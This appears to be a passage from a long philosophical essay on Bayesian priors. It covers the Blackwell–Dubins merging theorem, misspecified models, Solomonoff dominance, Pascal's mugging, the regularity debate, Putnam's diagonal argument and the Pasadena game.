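In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the main theorem on when agents who see the same evidence eventually come to agree. It does not guarantee agreement for an agent that has excluded something the others allow. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture that includes a proof, states the theorem for two agents, with probabilities P and Q, who observe the same endless stream of data. The theorem requires that P exclude nothing that Q allows, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future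 event shrinks to zero.

If agent P excludes nothing that agent Q allows, Q is certain that the two will come to agree, but P need not be. Suppose P gives probability 1/3 to each of three chances of heads, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, while Q gives 1/2 to each of 0.3 and 0.6. Q is certain that they will come to agree, but P gives this a probability of only 2/3. If the chance is in fact 0.9, P becomes almost certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be 0.9, while Q continues to give that probability zero, so their disagreement grows towards the maximum. Both agents can be certain of eventual agreement only if neither excludes what the other allows.

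The theorem does not explain why the agent with the uniform prior learns. A coin with a chance of exactly 0.9 has a long-run frequency of 0.9 with probability 1, but the uniform prior gives that frequency probability zero, so the theorem's condition fails. QuantEcon simulates two agents with opposite continuous priors who watch 600 tosses of a coin with a chance of 0.65. Their predictions for the next toss start at 0.11 and 0.89 and end only about 0.01 apart, though their probabilities for some future event still differ by 0.23. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why they converge. Both agents will always give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. They can still make good predictions about the next toss, or the next thousand, but they can never believe this true claim about the whole sequence.

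An agent that assigns probability 0 to a true hypothesis can't discover the error by consulting its own probabilities. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) describes a theorem about hypotheses concerning a sequence of coin tosses. For any such hypothesis, a Bayesian agent assigns probability 1 to its own probability converging to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. The theorem holds trivially for an excluded hypothesis. The hypothesis keeps probability 0 even if it is true, but the agent assigns probability 0 to that case. Gordon Belot has criticised Bayesian epistemology for requiring agents to have this confidence even about hypotheses that no finite evidence could confirm or rule out, such as that the sequence eventually becomes constant.

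### Where a misspecified agent ends up

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses *misspecified* if it leaves out the truth. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the agent's probability eventually concentrates on a set that depends on the model, the prior and the actual distribution of the data (*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, 1966). When the data are a random sample, it concentrates near the points in the prior's support with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth (Kleijn and van der Vaart, *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, 2006). A point is in the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability, so 0.9 is in the support of a uniform prior on [0, 1] but not of one that allows only 0.3 and 0.6.

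The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts than the truth does. For each outcome, take the logarithm of its true probability divided by its probability under the hypothesis, and then average over the outcomes using their true probabilities. If the true chance of heads is 0.9, the divergence of 0.6 is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226 per toss,

and that of 0.3 is about 0.794. The difference, 0.568, is the average growth in the logarithm of the odds, so each toss multiplies the odds for 0.6 by about 1.76.

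The hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth may not be the numerically closest one. If the true chance of heads is 0.01 and the agent considers only 0 and 0.5, the first head rules out 0 and leaves the agent certain of 0.5. The agent then expects heads on half of all tosses, when the coin lands heads on about 1% of them.

Berk also found that the set may contain several points and that the agent's probabilities may never converge on one of them. For example, an agent might observe tosses of a fair coin but consider only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads, with equal initial probabilities. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails is typically around 100, which makes the odds about 5 × 10^47 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. But the lead switches between heads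 and tails infinitely often, so the agent alternates forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and the other.

### What a positive weight guarantees

Solomonoff's prior protects against misspecification by leaving out very little. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, presents the argument for any countable class of probability distributions over sequences of symbols from a finite alphabet. The agent gives each distribution a positive weight and predicts with the weighted sum, M. If the true distribution is μ and has weight w, then for every finite sequence x,

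M(x) ≥ w × μ(x),

because w × μ(x) is one of the terms in the sum and the others are not negative. This property is called *dominance*. It follows that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) can never exceed ln(1/w). The expected value of this logarithm is the total prediction loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and added up over all time. A finite total means that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1 according to μ.

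Suppose an agent gives the chance 0.9 a weight w of 1/1,000. Its expected total loss cannot exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9, over any number of tosses. An agent that excludes 0.9 and relies on 0.6 loses 0.226 per toss on average, so its expected total loss passes 6.9 after about 31 tosses and keeps growing. When w is zero, ln(1/w) is infinite, so the theorem puts no finite limit on the loss.

Solomonoff's prior gives every computable distribution a positive weight of about 2^-K, where K is the distribution's Kolmogorov complexity, so the guarantee covers them all, and the limit on the total loss is proportional to K. But no program can calculate this prior's predictions to a chosen accuracy, and Hutter proves that no prior with calculable predictions can dominate every computable distribution. For any prior with calculable predictions, a program can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s by always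 choosing a next digit whose probability under the prior is at most slightly above 1/2. The prior's probability for the first n digits then shrinks roughly like 2^-n or faster. The prior must therefore give this sequence zero weight, because the probability could never fall below a positive weight.

Every agent with computable predictions therefore assigns probability zero to some computable sequence and never learns to predict it. This weakens the argument from learning as an objection to all exclusion, but particular exclusions can still be unjustified, since an agent can choose which hypotheses to leave out and how closely the remaining ones approximate them.

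### When a wrong exclusion does little harm

Suppose the agent excludes 0.9 but keeps 0.89. The divergence is now only about 0.0005 per toss, so the agent would take around 1,900 tosses to lose one unit, which the agent relying on 0.6 loses in fewer than five. If someone offers bets that pay 1 unit on heads and cost 0.895, the agent wrongly refuses them, but it forgoes only 0.005 units per bet on average.

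The small loss in prediction causes only a small loss in utility here because the stakes are fixed. With an unbounded utility function, a hypothesis about people the agent will never observe can make an enormous difference to the value of the agent's options. Excluding that hypothesis could therefore lead to a disastrous choice even though it never leads to a wrong prediction.

A kept hypothesis is a good substitute for an excluded one only if the differences in utility between the available options are also nearly the same under both. Exclusions that make expected utilities converge often leave no such substitute, because they remove hypotheses with extreme utilities. The agent's successful predictions can't show that the exclusion was harmless.

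### The argument from hypothetical updates

Another argument uses learning to put a lower limit on the probability of a mugger's claim. The mugger says he will save 10^10^10^10 lives in other dimensions if you give him five dollars. You might refuse because you think the probability that he is telling the truth is below 1/10^10^10^10, which would make the expected number of lives saved less than one.

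Now imagine that he leads you through what looks like a portal, and that you spend several days travelling between dimensions exactly as he predicted. Call this experience E, and let T be the hypothesis that he is telling the truth. The alternative, R, is that ordinary physics is correct and you are a random fluctuation, known as a Boltzmann brain. This is a brain that forms by chance from scattered matter, complete with false memories. If you would trust the stranger more than R after all this, then P(T | E) > P(R | E). By Bayes' rule,

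P(T) × P(E | T) > P(R) × P(E | R),

and since P(E | T) is at most 1,

P(T) > P(R) × P(E | R).

One estimate of the chance that a given region of matter forms a brain in exactly your state is e^-(10^66). If several days of experience contain about 10^12 bits of information, the chance that a fluctuation produces that particular experience is about 2^-(10^12). Multiplying the two gives roughly 10^-(4.3 × 10^65). This is far larger than 1/10^10^10^10, because 4.3 × 10^65 has only 66 digits, while the exponent in 1/10^10^10^10 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. So your present probability for the stranger's claim is already far above 1/10^10^10^10, and the expected number of lives is enormous.

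#### Testing the premises

The estimates hardly matter. Even if the brain is replaced with an entire star system that forms by chance, with a probability of e^-(10^100), the exponent has only about 100 digits.

The argument needs R to have positive probability. If you assign R zero probability, you can use another sceptical hypothesis instead, such as that you are dreaming or drugged. These hypotheses are more probable than a random fluctuation, so they set a higher limit on P(T), but it is also harder to accept that you would believe the stranger rather than conclude that one of them was true.

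Most of the disagreement concerns the premise that you would trust the stranger more than R. If an agent follows Bayes' rule, its present probabilities already determine what it would believe after E. The premise therefore helps you find out what P(T) is by asking an easier question, but it is not independent evidence about P(T). A person who is confident that P(T) is lower can use that to reject the premise.

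The adventure may also fail to support T's claim about how many lives are at stake. Let T* be the hypothesis that the portal and the other dimensions are real but only 10^10 lives are at stake. If T* predicts the adventure just as well as T does, the experience leaves the odds between them unchanged, so you could come to believe in the portal without believing in the number. A defender of the argument can reply that the stranger has been right about everything you could check, so it would be odd to assign a probability below 10^-(4.3 × 10^65) to his being right about the number too.

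But the premise can't hold for every number. Suppose that for each N, you imagined a similar adventure supporting the claim that exactly N lives are at stake, and trusted the stranger over R each time. Every such claim would then have a probability above about 10^-(4.3 × 10^65). Since only one of them can be true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most about 10^(4.3 × 10^65) claims can meet this standard. For all other values of N, a coherent agent must consider the claim less probable than R even after days of vivid evidence. This doesn't justify refusing to pay, because 10^10^10^10 has a very short description and could easily be one of the exceptions, but it does show that refusing to be persuaded by such an adventure isn't always irrational.

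#### What someone who assigns zero must answer

The argument applies to utility-penalising priors as well as to exclusions. The leverage penalty also puts P(T) below the limit, so an agent with that prior would still think R more probable than T after the adventure.

If someone gives T a probability of exactly zero but gives a positive probability to R, or to any other hypothesis that allows E, then P(E) is positive and P(T | E) is zero. They must accept that a lifetime of such travel, with every prediction confirmed, would leave them as certain as they are now that the stranger is lying. They avoid this commitment if they exclude every hypothesis that allows E, but then they give probability zero to an experience they can easily imagine having, and they could not use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe if they had it.

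An agent could exclude T and keep T*. It would then learn about the portal normally, and its predictions would be as good as anyone's. But it would still have to explain why no evidence of the stranger's honesty could ever support the larger number, and at what number between 10^10 and 10^10^10^10 evidence stops making a difference.

Finally, they could admit that the adventure would change their mind. But an agent that follows Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero by conditioning on E when P(E) is positive, so they would have to plan to break the rule or concede that zero was never their real probability for the claim.

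## Must every possibility have positive probability?

An agent could avoid these commitments by never giving a possibility probability zero. Regularity is the claim that rationality requires this. If regularity is true, every prior that excludes a hypothesis is irrational, even if its expected utilities are well behaved. Philosophers have debated regularity since the 1950s, but their usual examples are darts, physical constants and endless runs of coin tosses. Conclusions about these may not apply to the rules a machine might follow.

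### What counts as a possibility

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls a probability function regular if it gives 0 only to contradictions and 1 only to logical truths. This is the logical version of regularity, while a metaphysical version forbids zero for anything that could have been the case. The two differ over a claim such as "water is not H2O", which is logically consistent but which many philosophers think could not have been true. An evidential version forbids zero for anything that the agent's evidence leaves open.

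Abner Shimony and John Kemeny, who argued for the norm in 1955, called it *strict coherence*. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended it in 1980, though Lewis imposed it only on the probabilities an agent would have before any evidence. As Hájek points out, anyone who updates by Bayes' rule ends up violating the logical version. For example, when button 1 printed 2, Seven's probability fell to zero, although Seven is not a contradiction. Lewis's restriction removes this conflict. The evidential version does too, because the evidence that lowers Seven's probability to zero also rules it out as a possibility.

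A prior that assigns Double zero probability violates all three versions, because Double contains no contradiction, a machine could surely work that way, and Double is consistent with everything the agent has seen.

*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) defines regularity so that an agent may give zero probability only to what it is certain is false. An agent that is certain Double is false can therefore give it zero probability without violating this definition. To criticise such an agent, we need a further principle, for example that a rational agent is never certain of something that neither logic nor its evidence establishes. An agent can therefore exclude Double either by removing it from the list of possibilities or by leaving it on the list with zero probability.

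An agent can also violate regularity without assigning zero to anything. In *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, Richard Pettigrew imagines someone who is exactly as confident that tomorrow will be rainy as that it will be rainy and hot, and who has no opinion about rain without heat. The only probability for rain without heat that fits the other two is zero. Pettigrew's "full" version of regularity therefore requires that the agent's probabilities can be extended to every proposition without giving any possibility zero. Real agents often exclude hypotheses in this way. An agent seldom explicitly assigns zero to Double, but it may work from a short list that omits Double.

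### The bet sold for nothing

Shimony, Kemeny and Skyrms argued from bets like the stranger's contract, under which the agent pays if Double is true and receives nothing otherwise. Easwaran sets out the premises, where A is any proposition that the agent considers possible:

1. A rational agent regards a bet on A as fair, to buy or to sell, if its price is the probability of A times the stake.
2. No rational agent regards a bet as fair if it might lose and can't win.
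3. Anyone who sells a bet on A for nothing might lose and can't win.

If A has probability zero, premise 1 makes nothing a fair price for the bet, which contradicts the other two premises.

Pettigrew extends the argument to the full version of regularity. Suppose the person in the weather example gives probability 0.5 both to rain and to rain with heat. They will sell a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy a bet that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot, each for £5. They lose £10 if it rains but isn't hot, and break even otherwise. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* sketches a proof that some set of bets like this exists for anyone who violates the full version.

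One reply is that only a certain loss shows irrationality, not a merely possible one. Easwaran thinks this is too permissive, since a rational agent would then take a risk in return for nothing. He instead weakens premise 1 so that a bet is favourable to buy below its expected value and favourable to sell above it, but the premise doesn't cover a price equal to the expected value. At that price the agent may consider something else, such as that selling might lose and can't win.

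This change leaves the ordinary Dutch book argument for the probability axioms intact, so it is not special pleading against regularity. If an agent loses £1 in every possible case on a set of bets at fair prices, we can shift each price a few pence in the agent's favour and the agent still loses. No such adjustment works for the bet on A, because any positive price gives the seller some chance of a gain.

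The reply works when the price is exactly zero, but an agent that excludes Double will also sign the contract for a penny, whatever the penalty. Timothy Williamson made a similar point with a bet in which the seller receives a penny but will be tortured if a proposition with probability zero turns out to be true. Easwaran answers that the example proves too much, since it would also rule out very small positive probabilities. He adds that our reactions to extreme losses may reflect risk aversion, so we should test our intuitions on moderate stakes.

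Someone with an unbounded utility function can't easily follow this advice, because extreme stakes caused the problem. Such an agent will refuse the penny if a penalty with a probability of one in a trillion is large enough, but no penalty will make it refuse if the probability is zero. The betting argument therefore has more force against an agent that excludes hypotheses with extreme utilities than against one that gives zero probability to a dart hitting an exact point on a dartboard. It has no force against an agent that is certain Double is false, since that agent sees no possible loss.

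### Dogmatism and confirmation

Lewis also argued from the way agents learn. He wanted P(H | E) to be defined for every proposition E that is true in some possible world. The usual formula divides by P(E), so an agent that can learn any possible proposition can't give any of them zero probability.

One answer is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Karl Popper did. Another, from Pruss, is that the argument covers only propositions that could serve as evidence. A multimeter's apparent reading could be evidence for beings like us, but the whole theory of relativity could not.

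The same distinction applies to the machine, where "Button 2 prints 4" could be evidence but Double could not, because it makes a claim about infinitely many buttons. Suppose an agent gives positive probability to exactly those computable rules that print 0 from some button onwards. Every possible finite record of outputs matches at least one of these rules, so it has positive probability. The agent can therefore always update by Bayes' rule, even though Constant and Double both have probability zero.

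Lewis also argued that someone with a zero prior "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Updating on evidence that had positive probability can't raise a probability from zero, and this is not in dispute. But the argument also assumes that, for every possibility, some evidence would make a reasonable agent confident in it, and this premise is disputed.

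Easwaran responds with a dilemma. If an agent can learn propositions to which it assigned probability zero, then basic conditional probabilities let it become confident in other probability-zero propositions. If it can't learn any such propositions, then stubbornness about them seems harmless, because nothing it could learn would be good evidence for them. For example, no measurement will establish that a physical constant has one exact value rather than another extremely close to it.

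Double doesn't fit either half of the dilemma. Suppose the agent that keeps only the rules ending in zeros presses a thousand buttons, and each prints twice its own number. The agent had given this record positive probability, and most people would cite it as evidence for Double. The agent may predict the next outputs well, because it keeps rules that double for a very long time before changing to 0. But the charge of dogmatism is fair here, because the agent remains certain that the doubling will stop, and nothing it sees could make it doubt this.

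The charge is weaker for some of the hypotheses that make expected utility diverge. One such hypothesis is that m happy people live somewhere the agent will never observe. It gives every observation the same probability as a hypothesis that describes the same observable world without them, so no evidence changes the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities. An agent who excludes the hidden people therefore ignores no evidence in their favour. But the hidden people may be a consequence of a theory that also makes distinctive predictions about what the agent can see. Excluding them would then mean excluding the theory, or at least that version of it, and observations could support the theory.

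Pruss's demand that a theory like relativity be confirmable within a reasonable time doesn't support regularity either. As we saw, it rules out some very small positive probabilities as well as zero. No agent can satisfy it for every hypothesis. There are infinitely many computable rules, but if a theory needs a prior of at least 10^-100 to be confirmable in time, at most 10^100 mutually exclusive theories can have such a prior. The demand gives an agent reason to keep the theories it takes seriously, but no reason to keep the rule that prints 9^9^9^9 on every untested button.

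### Too many possibilities

The best-known argument against regularity is that an agent with real-number probabilities can't satisfy it if there are uncountably many mutually exclusive possibilities. At most n of these possibilities can have a probability of 1/n or more, since otherwise their total would exceed 1. Every positive probability is at least 1/n for some whole number n. We can therefore list all the possibilities with positive probability by taking those with probability 1, then those with at least 1/2, then at least 1/3, and so on, adding finitely many at each stage. An uncountable set can't be listed, so most of its members must have probability zero.

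Hájek generalises this result. He argues that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", which are possibilities that have zero probability, an infinitesimal probability, a vague probability covering a range of values, or no probability at all. Anyone who defends regularity by ruling out zeros must accept one of the other three.

A prior can give positive probability to at most countably many mutually exclusive hypotheses. This limit doesn't justify excluding any computable hypothesis, because there are only countably many of those. But there are uncountably many uncomputable sequences, so even Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable hypothesis, must give zero probability to most of the sequences that could in principle occur.

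#### Infinitesimal probabilities

Lewis and Skyrms wanted to save regularity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson had proved that there are consistent number systems, the *hyperreals*, that contain such numbers and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

In 2007 Williamson argued that infinitesimals don't help with a fair coin that lands heads forever. Easwaran restates the argument with two fair coins. Someone tosses the first coin every second from second 1 onwards, and the second coin every second from second 2 onwards. Consider three events:

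- A1: the first coin lands heads on every toss.
- A2: the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first.
- B1: the second coin lands heads on every toss.

A1 and B1 should be equally probable, because they describe the same kind of sequence with a different starting time. B1 and A2 should also be equally probable, because they concern fair coins tossed at the same times. But A1 requires one more head than A2, so P(A1) is half of P(A2). P(A1) is therefore half of itself, so it must be zero. The argument uses only ordinary arithmetic, so it holds for infinitesimals too.

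A defender of infinitesimals can reject one of the equalities. Ruth Weintraub, for instance, argues that B1 is more probable than A1. Easwaran doubts that our intuitions can distinguish two events being equally probable from neither being more probable. He also has a separate objection to hyperreal probabilities. Suppose we look for a lower bound for P(A1) by imagining that the tosses continue up to some infinitely large whole number N. Getting heads on every toss up to N has probability 1/2^N and implies A1, so P(A1) must be larger than 1/2^N. But for any infinitesimal, we can choose N so that 1/2^N exceeds it. P(A1) would then have to be larger than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real number, and no hyperreal number is both.

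Williamson's argument assumes that the coin is fair, so it is not a general reason to give probability zero to computable hypotheses such as an endless run of heads. An agent that is unsure whether the coin is fair can give a positive probability to the coin having two heads, and an endless run of heads then has a positive probability too. For this agent, the first toss is also evidence about the later ones, so A1 is no longer half as probable as A2.

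Matthew Parker's *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* gives an objection from symmetry that needs no infinite sequence of events. A line runs from the centre of a dartboard to its edge, a second line is one radian further round, and the lines continue this way forever. No two lines coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating all the lines by one radian moves each to the position of the next, so the result is the original set without its first line.

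A regular prior must give the original set a higher probability than the rotated one, because the dart might hit the line missing from the rotated set. So the probability of hitting a pattern depends on its orientation, even if nothing about the board or the thrower favours any direction. Allowing infinitesimal probabilities doesn't prevent this, since the argument assumes little more than that the probabilities of two non-overlapping sets add up. Parker concludes that regular physical chances can't come from laws that are the same in all directions, and that regular beliefs can't be neutral between directions.

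A prior over an infinite list of computable hypotheses must favour some over others, whether or not it gives any of them zero probability. The probabilities have to add up to 1, but their total would be infinite if every hypothesis had the same positive real probability, and zero if every hypothesis had probability zero.

Infinitesimals might still seem to offer a compromise to an agent that wants to exclude hypotheses, since it could satisfy regularity by giving each of them an infinitesimal probability. An infinitesimal times any ordinary utility is still infinitesimal, so one such hypothesis could break a tie between two options but never outweigh an ordinary difference in their expected utility. For example, the agent would refuse to sign the stranger's contract without payment, but would sign it for a penny.

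An agent that gives these hypotheses infinitesimal probability would still learn no more than an agent that gives them zero. Easwaran shows that an infinitesimal probability stays infinitesimal unless the evidence was itself infinitesimally probable. The sum of infinitely many infinitesimals is also not generally well defined, as Parker notes, so an agent with infinitely many of these hypotheses could again be left without an expected utility.

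### Zero without impossibility

Another argument for regularity starts from the claim that a possible proposition is more likely than a contradiction, which has probability zero. If a more likely proposition always has a higher probability, every possible proposition must have a probability above zero.

Easwaran calls it the "numerical fallacy" to assume that a difference in likelihood always appears as a difference in probability. A model of an agent's beliefs contains a set of possibilities as well as their probabilities, and the set can reflect distinctions that the probabilities don't. For example, suppose the agent keeps Double in the set but gives it probability zero. "Constant or Double" then has the same probability as "Constant", but the agent can count it as more likely because it is true in every case where "Constant" is true and in one more. Conditional probabilities can also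 reflect such distinctions. An agent may regard p as more likely than q if p has the higher probability given that at least one of them is true.

*Not staying regular?* shows that this approach has a price. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves that the following claims can't all be true:

- Rational probabilities are real numbers.
- Whether an agent is more confident in one event than another depends only on set relations between the events, on inequalities between probabilities (conditional ones included), or on both.
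- Certain inequalities between conditional probabilities always imply a difference in confidence.
- Two particular and different orderings of the events in a lottery over the whole numbers are each rational for some agent.

Various philosophers have defended versions of the first three claims, though not necessarily together, and Thong considers the last at least plausible. The result means that someone who represents differences in likelihood by sets and conditional probabilities can't also accept all the other claims. It doesn't prove regularity, because one could give up any of the four.

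An agent that excludes infinitely many hypotheses has similar comparisons to make. Most people would find Double less far-fetched than the rule that prints 9^9^9^9 on every untested button. If both have probability zero, their probabilities don't reflect this difference, and inclusion can't rank them because neither hypothesis includes the other. The agent would need a separate conditional probability for Double given that one of the two is true. If both probabilities are positive, their ratio already gives the comparison.

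On Easwaran's diagnosis, the agent can give Double probability zero without committing itself to the false claim that Double is impossible. This is a reply to an argument that zero is forbidden, but it isn't a reason to choose zero.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

One argument does show that an agent must exclude some computable hypotheses if a program can calculate the agent's predictions. Hilary Putnam published it in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg describes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam thought an adequate method should eventually detect any computable pattern and should itself be computable. He showed that no such measure of confirmation can meet both conditions.

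The earlier result about computable predictions rests on the same construction. Take any prior over endless sequences of 0s and 1s, and suppose that a program can calculate its predictions to within 1/6. We can use this program to write a sequence one bit at a time:

- Estimate the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
- If the estimate is 1/2 or less, write 1. Otherwise, write 0.

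The true probability of the bit we write is at most 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The first n bits together therefore have a probability of at most (2/3)^n, which is about 0.017 for 10 bits and 2.5 × 10^-18 for 100. The complete sequence can't be more probable than its first n bits, for any n, so its probability is zero. Yet the sequence is computable, because we have described a program that writes it.

Hutter uses estimates in this way because a program may be unable to determine whether a number it can only approximate is exactly 1/2 or slightly more. The procedure could get stuck only if the prior gives some finite string probability zero, which leaves the predictions after that string undefined. But the prior then excludes every computable sequence that begins with the string, so the conclusion is the same.

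For example, the agent with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads gives probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1 after h ones in n bits. These are exact fractions, so we can write the less probable bit each time, or 0 if there is a tie.

| Bit number | Probability of a 1 | Bit written | Probability of the string so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 |
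| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 | 1/30 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/60 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 | 1/140 |

The result is 010101…, the alternating pattern that Lindley used to show the limits of such an agent. We can repair the prior by giving this sequence a probability of 0.1 and scaling down everything else. But the repaired prior is still computable, so the procedure finds another sequence it excludes, 10 followed by 010101….

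The problem remains after the agent has observed some bits, because we can copy those bits first and then start the procedure. The resulting sequence is an excluded hypothesis, since it agrees with all the data and still has probability zero. We can also insert any finite string between the data and the start of the procedure, which gives infinitely many excluded sequences. The same argument applies to the machine with numbered buttons. At every untested button, at least one of the outputs 0 and 1 has probability 1/2 or less, and a rule can always print that output.

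#### Attempts to escape

Putnam thought scientists could avoid this limit by considering hypotheses in the order people propose them and accepting the earliest one that fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the scientists will eventually accept it and keep it.

Sterkenburg replies that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can list all and only the computable hypotheses, so a supply that contained them all would be uncomputable. Bayesian agents also succeed if they are given the same supply, and both they and the method fail without it.

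Solomonoff's approach keeps every computable hypothesis and accepts a weaker kind of computability. Leonid Levin remarked in his thesis, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), that no computable measure is universal among the computable ones, and that this was one reason to introduce semi-computable measures. A program can approximate a semi-computable measure from below, with estimates that never decrease, but there may be no way to compute how close an estimate is.

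Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, asks how anyone would use such a prior. To make a prediction, the agent has to stop improving its estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictions are computable and Putnam's argument applies to them. If no program can decide when to stop, the agent has no procedure for making predictions. Putnam's argument also applies to any computable substitute for the prior. One such substitute, which *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses as an approximation, is a prior based on the shortest program that produces its output within a time limit.

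### What a computable agent may leave out

If rationality can't require the impossible, it can't require an agent with computable predictions to give every computable hypothesis a positive probability. A defender of regularity could reply that the norm describes an ideal, just as the axioms of probability require an agent to recognise every logical truth. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* grants, for the sake of argument, that an ideal theory may be valuable even if we can only approximate it. But no computable prior comes closest to this ideal. An agent can always add a missing sequence to its prior, as we did with 010101…, but infinitely many others will still be missing.

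But Putnam's argument doesn't justify excluding any particular hypothesis. For any computable rule, there is a computable prior that includes it. The agent can give the rule a probability of 0.1 and share the other 0.9 among the hypotheses it already had. Sterkenburg makes this point about Bayesian methods in general. Each one misses something, but there is no computable pattern that they all miss. An agent that excludes Double could therefore have included it.

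The argument also doesn't favour excluding hypotheses with large utilities. The sequence it produces depends only on the agent's predictions, so it would be the same if the agent had a bounded utility function or none at all. The exclusions it forces don't guarantee that expected utilities converge either, since a computable prior can exclude almost every hypothesis and still give infinite expected utilities, as the variants of the 2011 example showed.

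According to Sterkenburg, Colin Howson holds that an agent's choice of which hypotheses get positive probability is its basic assumption about how the future will resemble the past. No prior can cover everything that might be true, so any such assumption leaves something out. On this view, excluding a hypothesis without proof may be permissible, but it is still an assumption about what the world is like. An agent that excludes a hypothesis because its utility would make an expected-utility sum diverge has a different kind of reason, since the size of a utility is not evidence about which rule the machine follows.

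## Excluding hypotheses for the sake of choice, and the alternatives

An agent may have a practical reason to exclude a hypothesis if keeping it would leave the agent unable to choose between its options. Hájek and Smithson argued that even one hypothesis can have this effect. Their example is the Pasadena game, a coin-tossing game whose payoffs alternate between gains and losses.

| First head on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
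|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

The sum of the last column depends on the order of its terms, so the game has no expected utility. In *Vexing expectations* (2004), Nover and Hájek argued that decision theory gives no guidance here, where we want it. They rejected the replies that one order of summation is privileged, that decision theory should cover only finitely many states, and that it should allow only bounded utility functions.

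### How one game affects every choice

Nobody is likely to offer the agent this game, but the argument only requires that the agent can't rule it out. In full, the premises are:

1. The Pasadena game has no expected utility.
2. An option with any positive probability of leading to the game has no expected utility either.
3. The agent's evidence never completely rules out that an option will lead to the game.
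4. A rational agent gives positive probability to any contingent claim that its evidence leaves open.
5. A rational agent can sometimes choose between its options by comparing their expected utilities.

The first four premises imply that no option ever has an expected utility, which contradicts the fifth. To see why the second premise holds, suppose an option leads to the game with probability q and is otherwise worth r. Its expected utility would be

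q × (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …) + (1 − q) × r.

If q is 10^-100, every term of the series becomes much smaller, but we can still reach any total by reordering them. The expression has a definite value only if q is zero.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Hájek applied this to choosing between Chinese food and pizza. If either dinner might lead to the Pasadena game, even this easy choice has no answer. He described a similar dilemma for the St. Petersburg game. Giving the game any positive probability is practically irrational, because almost everything the agent might do then has infinite expected utility, but giving it zero seems theoretically irrational, because the agent's evidence is not that decisive. Hájek thinks we have to be dogmatic for practical purposes.

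De Blanc's theorem requires infinitely many hypotheses and a computable lower bound on their probabilities. Here a single hypothesis is enough, because its payoff is random and has infinitely many possible values. No positive weight on that hypothesis is low enough to help.

An agent could instead treat each possible length of the game as a separate hypothesis, and make the probabilities of long games fall faster than 2^-n so that its expected utilities converge. But if the agent gave a positive probability q to the claim that the coin is fair and the payoffs are genuine, it would have to give at least q × 2^-n to a first head on toss n. Its probabilities eventually fall below that for any positive q, so it has given the claim zero probability.

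This exclusion can be very narrow. Suppose some versions of the game end without a payoff if the first N tosses produce no head. If the agent gives the version with limit N a probability of 2^-N, for every N, its expected utility converges absolutely. Even if we count every loss as a gain, the total is about 1.39. The agent has given the unlimited game zero probability, but nothing it could observe in a lifetime would distinguish that game from one with a limit of 10^100 tosses.

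### Valuing the game anyway

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Easwaran suggested valuing a game by its *weak expectation*, the number that the average payoff is very likely to be close to after many plays. For the Pasadena game this is ln 2, or about 0.69. If one play is worth that much, a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing barely affects the choice of dinner.

However, Sprenger and Heesen note in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that if play continues forever, the average will, with probability 1, reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified version of the game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor guide to the value of a single play. Alan Baker's *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) instead argues that decision theory gives several conflicting verdicts on the game, and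 that it is right to be sensitive to order.

Weak expectations would not solve de Blanc's problem. A gamble has a weak expectation only if N times the probability of a payoff of size N or more shrinks to zero as N grows. The Pasadena game meets this condition, but the condition fails in de Blanc's case because his proof produces infinitely many hypotheses whose probability times the size of their utility is at least 1.

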